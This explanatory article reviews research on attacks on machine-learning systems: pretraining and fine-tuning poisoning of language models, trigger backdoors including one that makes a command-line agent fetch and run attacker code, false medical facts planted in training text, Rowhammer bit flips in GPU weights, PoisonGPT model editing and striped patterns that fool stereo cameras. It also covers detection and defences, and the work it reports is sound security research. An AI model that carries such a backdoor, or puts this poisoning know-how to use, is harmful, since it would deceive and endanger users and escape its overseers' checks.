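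The count also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. When the goal was a switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80% for all three dataset sizes they tried. They fitted a formula to these results,

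attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the k needed for any given success rate by only about five. Other formulas could fit the same data, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is a summary of their runs and not a law.

The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on other factors, including the learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update. In a set of 1,000 training examples, 20 had to be poisoned for the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo to succeed 80% of the time at the highest learning rate, and 90 at the lowest. The figure of 250 documents is therefore specific to one simple behaviour and one training recipe.

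Later training on clean data weakens a backdoor. In Pythia, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each tenfold increase lowered it by about the same amount. In Llama, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the rate close to zero. How fast a backdoor faded depended on how the poison had been spread through the data, but Souly and colleagues had too few cases to find a rule. Clean training can also help the attacker for a while. Freshly poisoned Pythia models sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, which might have revealed the backdoor. More clean training soon removed these mistaken responses, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

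### False medical facts

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied data poisoning that needs no trigger by simulating an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. Some of The Pile comes from edited sources such as medical journals, but 27.4% of its medical concepts come from unmoderated web sources, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025).

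TechSpot reports that the team chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write convincing articles with false advice. The fabrications described by NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the research, included a study of the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. In the first experiments, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens for models with 1.3 billion parameters. These models produced more harmful statements about the targeted topics and about medical topics the articles had not covered.

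Alber and colleagues then tested smaller amounts of poisoned data. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The attack used 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. At this level of poisoning, a little over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Tangermann's headline overstates this by describing the whole model as "compromised", since more than 90% of answers contained no such error, but a patient asking about a vaccine can't tell which answers are reliable.

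The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that three common remedies did not help significantly: instructing the model to follow the best medical evidence, giving it relevant abstracts from a medical database, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies may help more with a finished chatbot that has been.

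Checking the answers against a knowledge graph did work, at least in part. The graph is a database of facts in the form "drug A – may treat – disease B". The team's filter uses GPT-4 to extract such statements from an answer and looks for each one among 416,302 accepted relationships. If a statement has no match, the filter flags the passage as potentially harmful. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision).

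Precision depends on how common harmful passages are, and they were very common in this test. The supplement also gives the filter's overall accuracy, 78.1%. Together, the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the filter flagged 56% of the harmless ones. If only seven of a chatbot's next 100 answers were harmful, the filter would flag six of them at the same rates, along with about 53 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 11%. A hospital could use the filter to send answers to a human reviewer, but it would be poorly suited to blocking them automatically.

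### Secret triggers and open falsehoods

Both kinds of poisoned model passed ordinary tests, but for different reasons. The backdoor went undetected, like the one in the sign reader, because no test question contained the trigger. More questions without the trigger would not have exposed it either. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia with the original on eight benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point.

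Anyone who asked the model about vaccines could encounter the false medical claims without using a trigger phrase, and human reviewers found them by reading its free-text answers. The benchmarks probably missed them because their questions are mainly multiple-choice or yes-or-no, come from across medicine, and rarely touch the targeted topics. Testers who suspect that a particular subject has been poisoned can check by asking the model about it, but testing for a backdoor still requires guessing the trigger.

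The amount of clean data should also matter more for false facts. The training data contains both true and false statements about vaccines, so the balance between them ought to affect what the model learns. Alber and colleagues reasoned this way when they estimated the cost of attacking Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. They multiplied their 2,000 articles by 20 to get 40,000, which would cost under $100. If only the number of articles mattered, as it did for the gibberish backdoor, 2,000 would have been enough.

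A study of general damage supports the idea that share matters there. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share. Under this law, cutting the share tenfold divides the damage by 10ᵃ. Both C and a increased with model size, and both also shifted during training.

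Halder and colleagues found it surprising that a was not a whole number. A fully trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. If a little poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, the loss should rise by about ε². They proved that smooth training problems of this kind generally give a = 2. They attribute the different exponents to the many rare but informative examples in language. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of this information, while one that doesn't gives the poison more weight.

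In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the exponent a also depended on the amount of data. When rare examples have a certain frequency (a tail exponent of 4), a is 1.5 if data are plentiful and 0.67 if they are scarce relative to the number of weights. Reducing the poison tenfold would then reduce the damage about 32-fold with plentiful data but less than fivefold with scarce data. The link from this model to real language models is a hypothesis, but the model shows why a small share of poison can do more than negligible damage.

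### From experiments to deployed models

These experiments differ from an attack on a commercial chatbot in the size of the model, the behaviour the attacker wants, the training that follows, and the filters the poisoned text has to pass. Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and chose a behaviour, producing gibberish, that is easy to measure, does little harm, and is obvious to users. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

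Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned each into an agent that types commands into a computer. Poisoned text, which made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, was meant to make the agent respond to a trigger by writing a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. All later training was clean and had three stages: example conversations, human preferences, and automatically scored practice on command-line tasks.

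The backdoor survived, as the success rates after all three stages show:

| Parameters | Trigger: an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent wrote the command in at least one of 32 attempts, whether or not a computer would have run it. An agent that writes the command in 2% of its attempts would score 48% by this standard. They justify the standard by noting that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. On clean inputs, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

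The file path is the more worrying trigger because it contains only a company's name, which occurs naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker does not have to insert anything after deployment. The poison's wording also made a large difference. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, like a technical note, gave the 92.7% in the table, while imitations of a conversation with an agent gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean conversations overwrite an imitated response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

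Their study does not establish that 250 documents, the number Souly and colleagues needed, are enough for such a backdoor. When they reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command for only 1.4% of the prompts with the rare string. This is a far weaker effect with ten times as many documents, although it comes from a single training run. The study also does not test whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, because every model read the same 100 billion tokens. It is not fully independent of the work by Souly and colleagues, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers.

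In other experiments, fine-tuning removed much of the backdoor's effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on up to 1,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia. But these examples trained the models to do the exact opposite of the hidden behaviour, and a developer who did not know the behaviour could not choose examples so well.

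*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison planted in public discussions to favour one named entity over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the promoted entity by 18.6 percentage points. After instruction tuning, 7.4 points remained, or about 40%. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. Larger models therefore lost more of the effect here, whereas the agents' backdoors grew stronger with model size. The two attacks differ in many ways, but one possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning data often include text relevant to a general preference and almost never include a secret trigger.

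The poisoned text must also reach the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, but their study and the one by Hu and colleagues both put poisoned documents directly into the corpus. A commercial developer's filters would probably remove some of these documents, especially pages full of random tokens. If a filter removes 99% of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to survive has to plant 25,000. Filtering therefore makes the attack harder, but the required number does not grow when the developer adds more clean text.

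### Finding poisoned data and poisoned models

A standard way to search for poisoned data is to look for a small group of training examples that the model processes differently from the rest. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested two well-known detectors that do this on images with a small white square as the trigger. Both worked well on chest X-rays, where one found over 99% of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate tested. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, that detector flagged none of the 50,000 images and the other did little better than chance, even though the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

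The detector probably failed because poisoned images made up too much of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the attack moved another 5,000 into the target class, so half of that class was poisoned. The detector flags a group only if it makes up at most 35% of its class. When 5% of the whole training set was poisoned, the poisoned images made up about a third of the target class, and the detector caught 96% of them.

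In language models, the difficulty is usually that a detector has very few poisoned examples to group together. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, only about one training token in 619,000 came from a poisoned document. *GradSentry* (2026) notes that filters that compare examples need enough data and struggle when the clean and poisoned groups differ greatly in size. Its own filter for fine-tuning data scores each example separately by calculating how it would change the model's output layer, then removes examples whose effect is spread over unusually many directions.

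People cannot reliably spot poisoned data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images with subtle changes and correct labels. The same research found that several defences that rely on a trusted set of clean images fail if even 1% of that set is poisoned. Han and colleagues use a small set in which experts have confirmed some images as clean and others as poisoned, and compare the remaining images with both. On CIFAR-10, this method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in attacks without a trigger and discarded less than 2% of the training data. It needs a few confirmed cases to start from, and a developer who does not suspect an attack will not have them.

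Other defences work without finding the poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training texts into harmless versions. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) adds the defender's own poison during training to try to neutralise triggers the defender has never seen. When a model is already trained, for example one that a company has downloaded, the training data may not be available. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests ways of drawing out a backdoor in that situation without a clean model for comparison, but it assumes that the auditor knows what the attacker wants the model to do.

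For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each action before it runs. A system can confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it few permissions and ask a person to approve risky commands. These checks do not require knowing the trigger, because the attack still has to end in a command that the system can inspect. A false statement about a vaccine involves no command to intercept, so protection depends on checking the content of the answer.

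## A flipped bit in a stored model

An attacker who can change a finished model does not need to poison its training data. To run a model, a computer copies its weights from the stored file into memory, usually on a graphics card (GPU), a processor that does many multiplications at once. If one weight changes in memory, the model uses the wrong value until somebody reloads the file.

### Rowhammer

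DRAM, the common kind of computer memory, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell. The cells sit in rows, and the computer has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to touch by repeatedly reading its own data.

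Researchers first described Rowhammer in 2014, in the main memory of ordinary computers. Graphics memory looked like a harder target because GPUs take longer to access it and refresh it more often. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that graphics memory was vulnerable too. They tested four banks, or sections, of memory on each of three Nvidia cards, spending 30 hours on each bank. They flipped eight bits on the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, although the four banks hold only about 1% of its 48 gigabytes. The most sensitive cells flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row within one refresh period of 23 milliseconds. The other two cards, an A100 and a laptop RTX 3080, produced no flips.

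### One bit in a floating-point weight

Lin and colleagues then ran five well-known image classifiers on the A6000 and tried four of the flips on each. They made 50 attempts per flip, which took about half an hour per model. For each attempt, they moved the model in memory so that the weak cell held part of a different weight. They reported the worst result.

Two of the flips ruined all five models. One of them cut the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.02%, which is worse than guessing at random among the 1,000 classes. Across the models, eight attempts were enough on average for one of these flips to remove more than 99% of the accuracy. The other two flips never lowered accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

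The number format explains the difference. These models stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent e and ten hold a fraction m, and the value is

±2^(e−15) × (1 + m/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has e = 14, or 01110 in binary. The top exponent bit counts for 16, so flipping it gives e = 30 and turns the weight into 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Every weight smaller than 1 has a 0 in that position, and flipping it multiplies almost any such weight by 65,536. The term with that weight then dominates the weighted sum, and later layers receive little else. The two harmful flips hit this bit, while the two harmless ones hit the fraction.

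Lin and colleagues also tried the attack on models with 32-bit weights, but it did little damage because none of the weak cells they had found lined up with a weight's top exponent bit, which is in the last of its four bytes. The flips that hit the exponent of a 16-bit weight landed in the middle of a 32-bit weight's fraction. The researchers expect that a longer search would find a suitable cell.

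| Format of a weight of 0.5 | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| 16-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 32-bit floating point | Fraction bit in the second byte | 0.501 |
| 32-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer, largest weight 0.5 | Top bit | −0.004 |

### Why 8-bit models are safer, and where they are not

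Developers often convert a model's weights to 8-bit integers to save memory, a step called quantization. Each integer z, between −128 and 127, represents the weight s·z, where s is a scale that many weights share. If the largest weight in the group is 0.5, s is 0.5/127, or about 0.004. Flipping the top bit changes z by 128 and the weight by about 0.5, which is the largest change that flipping one bit of z can cause.

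However, quantized models usually keep a few numbers in a more precise format. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that these numbers are the most vulnerable to bit flips. In image models they are mainly biases, constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, and software stores them as 32-bit integers. Flipping bit k of a bias changes it by s·2ᵏ, so flipping one of the highest bits can move it by more than a billion steps, while a flip in an 8-bit weight moves it by at most 128. In one classifier, a single random flip among the more precise numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip among the 8-bit weights.

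Abumandour and colleagues tested six image and speech networks and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Up to 64 random flips across all the parameters left the median accuracy of most models almost unchanged, because at least 90% of the bits in every model are in its 8-bit weights. When they confined the flips to the high-precision numbers, all ten models fell to the level of guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. As with pixels, testing random changes is a poor way to predict the effect of chosen ones.

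This attack also needs less information than earlier ones, which search for particular bits and so require the weights and some test data. It needs only the model's architecture, which determines where the high-precision numbers are, because a flip anywhere in those numbers works. Updating the model does not reliably undo the damage. When Abumandour and colleagues kept training the six smaller networks for 50 rounds and flipped up to four bits per round, four of the networks dropped to chance accuracy every time. The other two partly recovered between flips, but their average accuracy still dropped from about 95% to 16.4% and 24.6%.

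Those results assume that every chosen bit can flip. On a real server with ordinary main memory, where only weak cells flip, the attack reduced the accuracy of nine of the ten models to at most 0.3 percentage points above guessing. The tenth, ResNet50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for guessing. Once the researchers had mapped the weak cells, an attack took about half a minute.

### What the attacker needs

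A Rowhammer attacker must run a program on the machine that holds the model, and the model's weights must lie next to memory rows that this program can activate. In the GPUHammer experiments, attacker and victim took turns on one GPU, as customers of some cloud services do. The memory manager immediately reassigned freed memory to the next program that requested it, so the attacker could get the weights placed on a known weak cell by freeing that memory just before the model loaded. According to Lin and colleagues, Nvidia's options for dividing a card's memory between customers, or for reserving whole cards for one customer, would prevent this. A car's computer normally runs only software that the manufacturer chose, so a rented GPU running a medical model is a more likely target.

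A collapse to 0.02% accuracy is also an availability breakdown that an operator would soon notice and could end by reloading the model.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained much finer control on the same card by flipping bits in the page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use. The attacking program could then read and write all of the card's memory. It copied a language model's weights and another program's secret keys. It also reduced image classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, without altering the classifiers' weights. An attacker with this access could also edit chosen weights to produce errors that few people would notice. The program then took over the host computer, so even a machine with a single user is at risk if that user runs untrusted code.

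### Error-correcting memory

The usual protection is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On these workstation cards, 8 check bits appear to protect each block of 128 data bits. These let the memory correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error somewhere else, and the memory then flips a fourth bit by mistake and continues operating.

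In the GPUHammer tests, ECC took up about 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default. After the GPUHammer attack was demonstrated, Nvidia advised customers to turn it on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

About a year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC was no longer enough. It introduced a more intense way of activating rows, which produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. ECC fails only when several flips share a block. If N flips fall at random among B blocks, about N²/(2B) pairs of flips will share one, so a thousand times as many flips produce a million times as many pairs. The four banks tested on the A6000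 contain about 33.6 million blocks. With GPUHammer's eight flips, the chance of even one pair was about one in a million. GPUThor flipped about 57,000 bits in four banks, for which the formula predicts 49 pairs, and the researchers found 53.

They counted those flips with ECC off. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering, and each one stopped every program on the card until somebody reset it. The researchers were also able to use these errors to take over the host computer, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip. This works only on computers without an active IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. A triple flip, which ECC did not detect, let them take over the computer even with the IOMMU on. They found one such flip in four banks, and preparing the attack took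 four days.

The four cards belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, from 2020. Two other teams attacked Ampere cards in 2026, and both needed the IOMMU off, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. Lin and colleagues also tried newer cards with similar memory and cards with two other memory types, and produced no flips on any of them. Some cards in the later Hopper and Blackwell generations have ECC inside the memory chips that turns on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC makes an attack harder, but several flips in one block can still defeat it. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a card is safe, since improved attacks raised the number of known flips on the A6000 from eight to tens of thousands.

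OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, summarised Nvidia's new August 2026 guidance for its members. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but as one layer of protection among several. It also tells operators to turn on the IOMMU, review who shares each card, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone does not fix the problem, which lies in the hardware. Monitoring also has a gap. Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

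### Models altered before anyone runs them

A supply-chain attacker can avoid this difficulty by changing the file before the victim downloads it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT. Its makers edited GPT-J, an open language model, to give false information on a chosen subject, then posted the result on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models.

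The editing method requires no retraining. It replaces one layer's table of weights W with W + u·vᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. When the layer receives an internal signal k, its output changes by u(v·k). The editor chooses v so that v·k is large when the text concerns the target subject and close to zero otherwise, which leaves most other answers unchanged.

Das and colleagues applied the same method to BioGPT, a biomedical language model. One edit was meant to switch the drug the model linked to pain from Tylenol to Mesna, which protects the bladder during chemotherapy. The edited models wrote less coherent answers than models trained on poisoned examples, so readers may notice this kind of tampering more easily.

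Checksums and signatures protect against some of these changes. A checksum is a short number computed from a file. With a modern cryptographic method, changing one bit of the file produces a completely different number. A user can compare the checksum of a downloaded model with the one its publisher announced. A digital signature also proves that the holder of a secret key approved that exact file, so an attacker who takes over the download page cannot pass off an altered model by posting a new checksum. But neither method tests whether the model was sound when the publisher approved it. PoisonGPT's makers could have signed their file, and the signature would have been valid.

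| Change | Publisher's checksum | Publisher's signature | Comparing weights in memory with the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the file on a mirror site | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Someone replaces both file and checksum | Misses it | Detects it, if the key is safe | Misses it |
| The publisher releases an altered or backdoored model | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
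| A bit flips in a loaded weight | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, if the check covers that weight |
| Someone alters library code in memory | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

To detect the third kind of change, a user needs a record of the model's provenance, meaning who trained it, on what data, and who has modified it since. A signed record would have shown that someone other than GPT-J's developers had edited the model. It would not reveal poisoned documents that the original developers had overlooked.

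Checks on loaded weights often miss some parameters too. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most defences against bit flips cover only the main weights, and one checks only the layers that earlier attacks would have chosen. The biases and other high-precision numbers most need checking. Including them would add little work, since they account for less than 0.04% of the parameter bits in the language models tested. Even then, a flip would affect every answer until the next check.

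## Striped patterns that mislead stereo cameras

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data, file or memory can still change what its sensors record. Many autonomous cars, drones and robots judge distance with a stereo camera, a pair of cameras mounted side by side. Stereo cameras cost less than lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. But they work only if the software recognises the same spot in both pictures, and a simple striped pattern can make it pick the wrong spot.

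### Distance from two pictures

A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one appears at almost the same position. Suppose a point lies z metres ahead and X metres to the right of the left camera. That camera records it f·X/z pixels from the centre of the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. The right camera sits b metres further to the right, a distance called the baseline, and records the point at f·(X − b)/z. The difference between the two positions is the disparity, d = f·b/z, so

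z = f·b / d.

The manufacturer measures f and b at the factory, so the software only has to find d. *DepthWorld* (2026), a robotics paper, calculates distances this way from images taken by the ZED 2, a commercial stereo camera.

The table below uses a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a baseline b of 0.3 metres, so f·b is 300. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes these values as common in self-driving cars.

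| True distance | Correct disparity | Result if the disparity is 2 pixels too small | Result if it is 2 pixels too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 60 pixels | 5.2 m | 4.8 m |
| 10 m | 30 pixels | 10.7 m | 9.4 m |
| 30 m | 10 pixels | 37.5 m | 25 m |
| 60 m | 5 pixels | 100 m | 42.9 m |

A two-pixel error in disparity hardly matters at 5 metres, but it can make an object 60 metres away appear 100 metres away. For small errors, each pixel shifts the estimated distance by about z²/(f·b) metres, where z is the true distance in metres, f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the cameras in metres. Doubling the distance therefore makes the error four times as large. Underestimating the disparity also shifts the estimated distance more than overestimating it by the same amount.

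### Why repeating patterns are ambiguous

To find the disparity, the software looks for a small patch of the left picture in the right one. It first warps both pictures so that matching points lie on the same row, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, and then searches only along that row. Block matching (BM), one of the simplest methods, adds up the differences in brightness between the two patches at each shift and keeps the shift with the smallest total. This works well for a number plate, which looks like nothing else on its row, but not for a repeating pattern, where several places look the same.

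Suppose a car 20 metres ahead has vertical stripes on its back that repeat every 5 pixels in the picture. The correct shift between the left and right images is 15 pixels, but shifts of 10 and 20 pixels also line up every stripe with another stripe. A shift of 10 pixels would put the car at 30 metres, and a shift of 20 pixels would put it at 15 metres.

In a perfect picture, the three matches would be about equally good, and something trivial would decide between them. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) traces the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. Sampling can favour the wrong match. For example, if a car is 19.5 metres away and has slightly wider stripes that repeat every 5.3 pixels, the correct shift is 15.4 pixels, but the stripes also line up at 10.1 and 20.7. A program that compares whole-pixel shifts will choose 10, which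 is only 0.1 pixels off a match, over 15, which is 0.4 pixels off. It therefore places the car at about 30 metres. If the car moves half a metre further away, the correct shift is exactly 15 pixels and the program chooses the right match.

As with a classifier's scores, a tiny change can decide which match wins, and here the runner-up is a whole stripe away.

Semi-global block matching (SGBM), a more advanced method, removes isolated mistakes by adding a penalty when neighbouring pixels have very different disparities. The penalty should help less if an entire striped area shifts together, since the only sudden jumps are then at the edges of that area.

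### From a wrong distance to emergency braking

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested their attack on BM and SGBM, on three neural networks that estimate depth (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch) and on SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo pictures with lidar data. They also tested two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. With the ZED2, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer. The maximum shift is larger in the farther direction, as one would expect from the lopsided errors in the table.

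These figures describe the camera's output. The effect on a car depends on the direction of the error. The car may brake too late if an obstacle seems farther away than it is, or brake unnecessarily if the obstacle seems closer. At 40 km/h, an error of 20 metres equals 1.8 seconds of driving.

The real-world test, run with a real vehicle and sensors at the University of Florida's controlled test site, produced unnecessary braking. The university's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system judged part of that vehicle to be too close. Half a second of the pattern was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The evidence for speeds of up to 40 km/h comes from CARLA, a driving simulator. A car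 at that speed travels less than 6 metres in half a second.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that sudden hard braking endangers the vehicles behind. How hard a car brakes, and how soon it recovers, depends on its planning and control software. The real-world test did not show the more dangerous failure, in which a car hits an obstacle after overestimating its distance.

Fences and other regularly spaced objects can also mislead the matching without an attacker, so Rampazzi regards the mistake as a safety problem as well as a security problem. Accidental cases may well be more common for now. In a keynote listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the car security specialist André Weimerskirch said that confirmed vehicle security incidents are still largely limited to theft and chip tuning, in which people modify a car's engine software.

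### An attack without gradients

Unlike attacks such as FGSM and PGD, the stripe attack needs no gradient or machine learning. It also works on BM and SGBM, which have no trained weights, so the weakness comes from the task of matching two pictures. Neural networks that perform this task share the weakness. They use a learned comparison of patches instead of a hand-written one, but a patch on a striped surface still has several plausible matches.

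An earlier attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), shone two light sources at a stereo camera to create glare in both pictures. The software matched the wrong spots of glare across the pictures and produced obstacles that did not exist. Stripes, by contrast, change the apparent distance of a real obstacle.

Other researchers did use optimisation, and some of them arrived at regular patterns. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating an optimised texture fooled stereo software in digital tests but worked poorly as a physical patch. Leaving regular gaps between the repeats, which produced stripes, made the patch much more effective. Optimising the stripes and the texture together produced patches that could fool an Intel RealSense camera under real conditions. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* searched for general patterns instead of optimising every pixel, and the patch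 it chose for physical tests also used repeated blocks. In those tests, a small ground vehicle carried two cameras, mounted at the height of an SUV's roofline, to within 2 metres of the patches, collecting about 144 pairs of pictures per test. The tests covered only the depth estimates, and no car had to react to them.

Optimised textures can have effects that plain stripes may not. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presented a texture designed to cover a whole three-dimensional object. In simulation, a human figure covered in this texture blended into the background of the depth map. The texture had little effect unless its design accounted for how it would look from both cameras. The study also included system-level experiments on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform.

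Some familiar defences don't work against this attack because the weakness is in the matching. Adversarial training, for example, teaches a model with inputs altered to fool it, but BM and SGBM are not trained models. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that state-of-the-art defences were ineffective against their attack. They propose detecting it from the similarity scores that the software computes when it compares patches. Stripes produce several nearly equal best scores, whereas an ordinary surface usually produces one clear best score. The software can detect these near-ties and suppress the false depth. The University of Florida reports that the team also modified the neural networks to respond differently when such patterns appear.

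Even after detecting that several matches are equally good, a cautious program may have to report that it doesn't know how far away the surface is. The car then needs another source of information, or a rule for driving towards something at an unknown distance. Treating every ambiguous fence as an obstacle would cause needless braking, while ignoring every ambiguous surface could make the car overlook a truck with striped doors.

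### Pulsed light and tape over the sensor

Two other findings from 2026 concern an even earlier step, the formation of the picture itself.

Many cameras produce high-dynamic-range (HDR) pictures by combining several exposures taken in quick succession. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. The method relies on the lighting staying the same between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted it by aiming a pulsed light at the camera. A 50-millisecond exposure may catch several pulses that a 0.8-millisecond one misses, so the exposures no longer match. Depending on the camera, the combined picture came out too bright, too dark or low in contrast.

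The darkest results came from an iPhone 16 Pro and a Wyze home security camera. Half of the iPhone's frames and a third of the Wyze camera's were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of matched strength. The comparison with steady light makes the effect sound larger than it was. In the Wyze test, pulsed light left the picture only slightly darker than no added light, with a median brightness of 9.0 compared with 11.2. Under steady light, the median was 68.2. The pulses also triggered the Wyze camera's spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials, while neither switched on in any of the twenty control trials. HDR may not explain the whole effect, because a camera without it also produced frames at least 50% darker than under steady light in 27% of cases.

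The driving test used a comma 3X, an add-on device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the light 3 metres in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker. OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when something blocked the way, but under the pulsed light it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal decisions, so the test does not establish that a moving car would have hit the cone. The attack is also much less effective in daylight. In simulation, the strongest light they tried changed the picture's brightness by 80% at night but by only 3.5% during the day.

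The proposed defence compares the exposures before combining them and discards one that doesn't match the others. It detected the altered exposure in all 756 test cases and reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. The test used simulated night scenes in which only the longest exposure was altered, and the researchers could not try the method inside a commercial camera.

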